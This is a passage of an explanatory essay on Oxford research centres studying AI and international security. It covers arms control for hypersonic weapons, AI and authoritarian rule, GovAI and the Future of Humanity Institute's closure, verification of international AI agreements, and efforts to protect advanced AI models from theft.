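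This is a good argument against a general limit, but a weaker one against measures aimed at specific dangers. Wilkening listed several such measures. Keeping hypersonic weapons out of agreed zones would lengthen their flight times and so give more warning. If states avoided putting conventional warheads on missiles that used to carry nuclear ones, an enemy would be less likely to mistake one for the other. And if they based nuclear and conventional forces separately, an attack on the conventional forces would be less likely to look like an attack on the nuclear ones. Governments can judge each measure by the problem it addresses, without first deciding whether hypersonic weapons are destabilising overall.

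Such agreements are still rare. The International Risk Podcast's *Hypersonic Missiles and Global Strategy* notes that no international arms control measure deals specifically with hypersonic missiles. Software is even harder to control because, as Williams pointed out, inspectors cannot count digital capabilities as easily as missiles. She saw rules about behaviour as a worthwhile first step. In 2022 the United States pledged not to test missiles that destroy satellites from the ground, and 154 states supported a similar UN resolution. A promise to keep people in charge of every nuclear launch would apply the same approach to AI, but rivals would find it much harder to check than a ban on satellite tests, which leave debris that anyone can track.

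### AI, elections and authoritarian rule

Kania and Williams were guests, but Akin Unver was a visiting fellow of the Centre. He wrote about how AI affects politics within states. In *Artificial Intelligence, Authoritarianism and the Future of Political Systems* (2018), he argued that automation increasingly drives elections, political decisions and citizenship. His examples included targeted political advertising, facial recognition, automated accounts that deepen polarisation, and online polls that bots can skew. Most of these are at least as familiar in democracies as in dictatorships, so his argument was broader than "authoritarianism" in the title suggests.

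In January 2019 the Centre listed a larger work on the same theme, *AI, China, Russia, and the Global Order* (Ahmed, Bajema and colleagues, 2018). Nicholas Wright, a researcher affiliated with Georgetown University and University College London, edited the volume for a US Department of Defense programme, but it does not represent official policy. Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations named one contributor from the Centre, the research affiliate Valentin Weber. Jeffrey Ding, who wrote on China's AI strategy, belonged to a different Oxford institution. Kania contributed a chapter on Chinese command.

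Wright made the volume's central claim. He argued that for decades liberal democracy had been the only plausible way for large industrial countries to make their citizens rich. AI might offer another by making tight control cheap enough to combine with a modern economy. Censors could block political discussion while letting through the information that businesses and scientists need. The state could also combine data from people's phones with tax, medical and police records to predict who might cause trouble. Citizens who knew this would censor themselves. Better data might also help officials plan the economy, which the Soviet Union did badly.

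Wright called this a plausible path but did not claim that it would work in the long run. Some of his contributors were more sceptical. Shazeda Ahmed, who did research in China, found huge technical and administrative problems in the local schemes that rate people's trustworthiness. James Lewis listed five factors that would limit the appeal of the Chinese model. By Weber's own figures, the system still needed a lot of human labour, with 6,000 censors employed by the company Bytedance and about two million people posting comments in support of the Party.

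Weber's chapter describes how China exports its methods. State agencies train foreign officials, as when the PLA's intelligence division taught Sri Lankans to filter websites. State-owned companies build large systems, including one in Venezuela with 30,000 cameras, under a $1.2 billion deal. Weber thought private companies mattered most, because the profit motive makes them keen to find new markets. He recommended that the United States consider sanctioning companies whose products it could link to human rights abuses, and that it help fund alternatives to Chinese-built networks.

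He also thought that China's technology gave it an advantage over Russia, which relies more on intimidation and distraction than on filtering. Jaclyn Kerr argued in the same volume that many countries would find the Russian approach easier to copy. Both could be right, since a government can buy Chinese cameras and also imitate Russian propaganda. A government's decision to adopt either approach does not show that control has made its country richer.

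Later evidence supports what Wright claimed about control. In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025) pointed to city-wide facial recognition, automatic removal of social media posts, and software that tries to predict crime. They concluded that the technical features these systems share now amplify authoritarian power.

Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez then traced how six AI systems came into use under different kinds of government. Private companies or public-private partnerships first developed four of them, and a security crisis helped bring four into use, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*. They stressed that AI can enable authoritarianism in democracies as well as autocracies, as PulseAugur's *AI systems can enable authoritarianism in democracies and autocracies* reports. This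 fits Unver's broad argument better than Wright's account of a contest between types of regime.

Other work suggests that there are limits to how far a regime can use AI to control people. In *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, an interview with Gultasli, the political scientist Anastasopoulos argued that a system's errors can provoke resistance to the regime that uses it. If software wrongly flags only 1% of people in a city of a million, the police will have about 10,000 innocent suspects, many of whom may have been loyal until then.

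*Democratization in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024), the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Democratization*, reports new data that cast doubt on whether autocracies prefer to buy their AI from China. Unver has co-written an article on the international AI trade for the same journal, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

None of these findings settles whether AI can help a tightly controlled country grow rich. Wright himself noted that China had no clear path beyond middle income without further opening, and that if its growth stalled, the state would still have its system of control. A country could therefore keep control without growing rich, so the two parts of his claim need separate tests.

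### Machine learning as a tool for diplomats

Tantum Collins of DeepMind presented a more hopeful use of prediction at the Centre on 25 April 2018. Collins worked on research and strategy for the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and had earlier co-written a book on military organisation with the American general Stanley McChrystal. He observed in the Centre's *AI, the Study of International Affairs, and the Art of Governance* that people often discussed how AI would affect global security but rarely how it could help the study of international affairs.

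Collins argued that machine learning can find patterns in political data, which are messy and have many variables. Better forecasts could help governments to act and perhaps to design new kinds of institution. The tools were already accessible, since computing power was cheap and social scientists could learn the methods online. The Centre agreed with him, which was unusual in its reports on guests. Its write-up, *Tantum Collins from DeepMind discusses AI...*, urged the discipline to embrace AI and called support for such research one of the Centre's core academic missions.

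Wars are hard to forecast because they are rare. Suppose that a civil war breaks out in one country in a hundred each year. A model that always predicts peace would be right 99% of the time but useless. A fair test has to measure whether the model gives higher odds of war to the countries where war breaks out, and it has to use events that happened after the model's training, so that the answers can't be in the training data. Even then, a government that acts on a correct warning may prevent the war, which would make the warning look like a false alarm.

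Designing institutions takes more than good forecasts. A model might show that countries with a certain kind of constitution rarely fight each other, but not whether the constitution prevents war or peaceful countries tend to adopt it. A government considering changing its own constitution would need to know which is true.

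## The Centre among Oxford's institutions on AI governance

While the Centre was holding its seminars, another Oxford group, the Governance of AI Program (GovAI), was also working on AI and international politics. GovAI, which also used the name Centre for the Governance of AI, belonged to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who had taught at Yale, led GovAI.

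### Two groups with different questions

The Centre's fellows and guests mostly discussed technology that armies, governments and companies already had or expected soon. The Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) concentrated on "transformative AI", which it defined as advanced systems whose long-term effects may be as profound as the industrial revolution's. GovAI also worked on more immediate problems, including malicious use of AI and China's AI strategy, so the two groups' work overlapped.

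Kania and Dafoe feared the same race for different reasons. Kania told the Centre's audience that rival armies might automate their decisions and lose control of a crisis. This could happen even with ordinary software if commanders relied on it too much. According to the University of Oxford's *Allan Dafoe*, Dafoe worried that a race between great powers would lead developers to cut corners on safety. That danger grows as the systems become more powerful.

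The Centre and GovAI used different methods because they asked different questions. The Centre's lunchtime seminars suited speakers with direct experience, such as a former head of GCHQ describing cyber-attacks. Nobody had experience of transformative AI, so GovAI studied it indirectly, through law, public opinion, international security and the history of earlier technologies. Dafoe recruited physicists, engineers, lawyers and philosophers as well as political scientists. GovAI's researchers also spoke at AI conferences and at events involving the European Commission, the House of Lords and the US Congress.

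The two groups also had different kinds of donor, though in both cases the donor had a firm view of the technology before the research began. The Centre's core funder was a technology investor, while GovAI's early grants came from philanthropists worried about what advanced AI might do. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, first recommended $299,320 to Yale for Dafoe's research, including two full-time assistants and part of the cost of working in Oxford. It then recommended £323,646 (about $430,000) to Oxford itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme* lists a further grant of $276,000, justified partly by a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at one in twenty or more. The three sums come to about $1 million.

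### Ding's study of China

Jeffrey Ding's work is a good example of GovAI's output on a subject the Centre also covered. Ding was a doctoral student in international relations at the time, according to DigiChina's *Jeffrey Ding*. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) set out to correct four common beliefs, using his own translations of Chinese policy texts, figures on the AI industry, and conversations with people who had advised Chinese companies and institutions.

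China's AI planning began before the national plan of July 2017. Local governments and companies were already making their own plans, and a month earlier the city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion fund. Ding found ministries, companies, laboratories and local governments pursuing their own interests under central guidance, contrary to the belief that Beijing runs everything from the top. As evidence that people in China were discussing AI safety, he cited a book by Tencent's research institute that called for "strong regulations", though other Chinese AI leaders dismissed such calls.

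The remaining belief was that China was winning an AI arms race. Ding tested it with an index of four drivers of AI development: hardware, data, research and the commercial sector. For each driver, he estimated a country's share of the world total. China scored 17 out of 100 and the United States 33, with China ahead only in data. He found that data would have to matter more than four times as much as each of the other drivers for China to draw level.

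This check is the best part of the index because it turns a vague argument about China's data into a claim that people can dispute. The inputs are weaker. One source Ding cited put investment in Chinese AI firms at $2.6 billion, against $17.2 billion for American ones. Another gave $9.6 billion and $14.8 billion. Chinese investment was therefore either 15% or 65% of the American level, depending on the source. Ding called the index a first cut and told readers to look at relative sizes instead of exact numbers, but these inputs make the relative sizes rough too. Investment was also shifting fast, with China's share of global funding for AI start-ups rising from 11.3% in 2016 to 48% in 2017.

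Ding said much less than Kania about the armed forces. He thought Chinese academic writing on AI and military revolution was "largely abstract and speculative", according to Shephard Media's *Deciphering China's AI militarisation*. That is a fair warning about Kania's evidence, since she relied heavily on what Chinese strategists wrote. But she was trying to establish what the PLA expected, and speculative writing can be good evidence of that even when it is a poor guide to the PLA's capability.

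Kania commented on Ding's draft, and Ding credited her with a point about how China built up its chip industry. Kania, Ding and the Centre's Valentin Weber all wrote for Wright's volume on AI and the global order. These were contacts between individuals, and there is no documented joint project between the Centre and GovAI.

### The end of the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) also closed, after nineteen years, and its closure is much better documented than the Centre's. According to FHI's closing statement, the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and closed it on 16 April 2024.

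The university's reasons are less clear. Its statement called the closure a "difficult decision" and praised the institute's contribution. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, dismissed this as a "non-statement" and quoted a more candid explanation, that FHI had grown too big for its place in the university without adjusting its relations with its neighbours. Sandberg (2024) wrote an insider's history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, and warned that it would be neither unbiased nor complete. The detailed accounts all come from FHI's side, so they may leave out some of the faculty's reasons.

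GovAI continued after its host closed. It is now an independent non-profit with Dafoe on its board, according to *Allan Dafoe*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI). Dafoe directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind and still holds a visiting fellowship at Oxford. Robert Trager also links GovAI to the university. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Public Roundtable on AI Governance in China* lists him as GovAI's international governance lead and co-director of AIGI.

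### Rules that rivals could check

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) has the broadest programme on AI and international politics at Oxford. Trager runs it with Maike Osborne, a professor of machine learning. According to AIGI's *International AI Governance*, its international work is about sharing AI's benefits, reducing its risks and preventing war among competing states with very different political systems.

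Its most substantial recent result directly concerns a problem Heather Williams raised at the Centre, which is that inspectors cannot count digital capabilities the way they count missiles. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) asked which international AI agreements states would be able to verify. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, in which developers could train large models across many small data centres, better algorithms would quickly get more from the same chips, armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and treaties might have to cover that secret work too.

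Their answer starts with chips because advanced AI needs specialised hardware, which is physical and therefore easier to control than data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and hide. In one scheme, states would install simple verification devices in data centres and build a separate data centre that both sides had inspected and trusted. The shared centre would run checks designed to let a state show it was keeping the rules without revealing what it was computing. The table gives Harack and colleagues' verdicts on six sample agreements.

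| Agreement | Can states verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share specialised AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
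| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The last two rows are the important ones for international security. A drone is harder to check than a data centre because it moves, runs its own software and belongs to an army that does not want foreigners to examine it. Harack and colleagues expect AI in weapons, the kind of AI that the Centre's guests discussed most, to stay the hardest to verify. A treaty could still ban certain weapons outright, but detailed rules on how weapons behave would depend largely on trust.

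The "yes" for data centres also depends on governments paying for the devices and letting rivals near some of their most valuable machines. They would have to prove, too, that they were not running forbidden computations elsewhere. Satellite pictures and signs of new power supplies can help find large hidden sites but are less useful for finding small ones, which matter if developers can spread training among them. Harack and colleagues have a good precedent for doing the technical work first. New ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War gave negotiators more options and helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible.

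Other AIGI work deals with who might negotiate. AIGI researchers worked with others from GovAI, RAND and the Carnegie Endowment on *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). A China group studies the country's AI industry and governance, and aims to support official and unofficial dialogues with Chinese organisations, according to AIGI's *China AI Governance*. Ding has returned to the subject as co-author of a paper that proposes specific topics for talks between the United States and China. AIGI first published the paper, and a computing conference accepted it in 2025.

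The newest part is a diplomacy lab led by Lucia Velasco and Reed Schuler, who worked for the US climate envoy John Kerry until 2024. Nuclear security, climate and trade have had decades to build up experienced negotiators, regular informal contacts and institutional memory, but AI has not. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Oxford AI Diplomacy Lab* describes private round tables and briefings to help fill that gap before issues reach formal talks. Kania recommended something similar for two governments in 2017, while the lab is meant for many.

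AIGI's largest published grant funds a programme in technical AI governance. Open Philanthropy recommended £4,251,555 over four years for the programme, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*. That is about thirteen times what Open Philanthropy recommended to Oxford for Dafoe's early research.

In the Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026), AIGI cites its current and former affiliates' senior posts at the EU AI Office and Britain's AI safety institute as evidence of its influence. These posts give AIGI access, but they do not show that its research changed any rule. The University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (2026) reports that Oxford Martin School researchers, including Amro Awad, one of Harack's co-authors, told parliamentarians that Britain hosts a lot of AI infrastructure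 but controls too little of it. A House of Commons committee published a similar warning the next day. The timing suggests that the committee had already reached its view, so its warning is not clear evidence of the researchers' influence either.

### Protecting AI from theft

The Blavatnik School, Oxford's school of government, launched the Oxford Programme for Cyber and Technology Policy (OxCTP) in March 2025. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, directs it with Brianna Rosen. The programme is the current Oxford body most like the Centre in its mixture of cyber security, AI and visiting officials. But the school traced the programme's origins to two of its own earlier projects, on cyber policy and on international law in cyberspace. The school's interest in military AI is older than the Centre. In 2014 it published *Killer robots - Regulate, don't ban*,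 a paper by Tom Simpson and Vincent Müller that it still lists under *Digital, Cyber and AI*.

In its main project, OxCTP is studying how governments and AI companies can stop attackers from stealing advanced AI systems. Open Philanthropy is funding the work for two years. RAND, an American research organisation, has proposed graded levels of security for AI developers, so the Oxford team is looking at what developers would need to do to reach them. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Oxford Programme for Cyber and Technology Policy*, the team will estimate the cost of each measure, examine what encourages or discourages companies from adopting it, and work out how far governments need to intervene. The project is to end with a report offering governments and companies a blueprint.

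The cost estimates could be especially useful. A company pays for its own security, but if a hostile state steals its model, other people bear much of the harm. The company therefore has reason to spend less than the public would want, and a government can't judge how large the shortfall is without knowing what better protection costs. Theft would also weaken agreements of the kind AIGI studies, because a state could obtain a powerful model without the large training runs that inspectors would look for.

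Guests at the programme's 2025 seminars included the head of Singapore's cyber security agency and OpenAI's national security lead. Rosen has also written on the subject for another institute. *After Mythos*, by Rosen and Covino, responded to Anthropic's disclosure that it had judged its Mythos Preview model too dangerous to release because of its cyber abilities. They advised the White House to plan for more than this one model, because an OpenAI model had reportedly shown similar abilities, and biosecurity risks were likely to follow. A model too dangerous to release is also an obvious target for thieves, which makes OxCTP's original question more urgent than it was in March 2025.

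### China policy and defence procurement

The Oxford China Policy Lab has the narrower purpose of producing research that helps reduce global risks from US-China rivalry. Scott Singer, its co-founder and director, is also a fellow of the Carnegie Endowment and an AIGI affiliate, according to Just Security's *Scott Singer*. He co-authored a 2025 paper with Bucknall, which lists those two affiliations but not the lab. Oxford's work on AI and China thus depends on a few people who belong to several organisations at once, much as the Centre's did.

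The Oxford Internet Institute, a department that studies the social effects of digital technology, researches how governments should regulate and use AI. The German Dieter Schwarz Foundation began supporting its programme on this subject in October 2021, and the programme was scheduled to end in October 2026. The institute's *Research Programme on AI, Government and Policy* mentions AI-guided munitions among the harmful technologies that governments may need to regulate, but most of its agenda covers civilian issues such as privacy, discrimination and public services.

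The Oxford Internet Institute also released a podcast on AI in defence in March 2025, in which a speaker gave several reasons why armed forces adopt AI slowly. According to the transcript, defence buyers avoid risk except in an emergency, their procedures do not suit the small companies that lead in applying AI, and the buyers are unsure what the rules allow. Clearer regulation might therefore speed up military AI as well as restrain it.

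### Kello after the Centre

Kello still works on the subjects the Centre covered, mainly cyber conflict. Besides his chair in technology and geopolitics, he directs Oxford's Academic Centre of Excellence in Cyber Security Research, a university-wide body sponsored by the National Cyber Security Centre and a public research council. His second book, *Striking Back* (2022), examines why governments have struggled to reduce cyber conflict and proposes a different strategy, "punctuated deterrence". One chapter covers data embassies, a subject related to his earlier work on Estonia.

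Kello's profile on the University of Oxford's website lists "artificial intelligence and algorithmic conflict" as one of five research interests. No title in its publication list, which runs to 2024, mentions AI. The most recent entries are about political trickery in democracies and about digital diplomacy and cyber defence. Some of the listed works may discuss AI without naming it in the title, but the list does not yet include a study of AI comparable to *The Virtual Weapon*, his book on cyberspace.

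On 23 February 2026 he joined Pauline Neville-Jones, a former chair of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, and the arms control expert Patricia Lewis on a panel at St Antony's College. Two MPs, Damian Hinds and Stella Creasy, hosted the panel as part of a series on what Parliament should do about new problems. Its subject was how AI will affect threats from states and other groups, conventional and hybrid warfare, and Britain's relations with other countries. The seminar was not to be streamed or recorded, according to the college's *Register to attend* page, and no account of the speakers' remarks appears to have been published.
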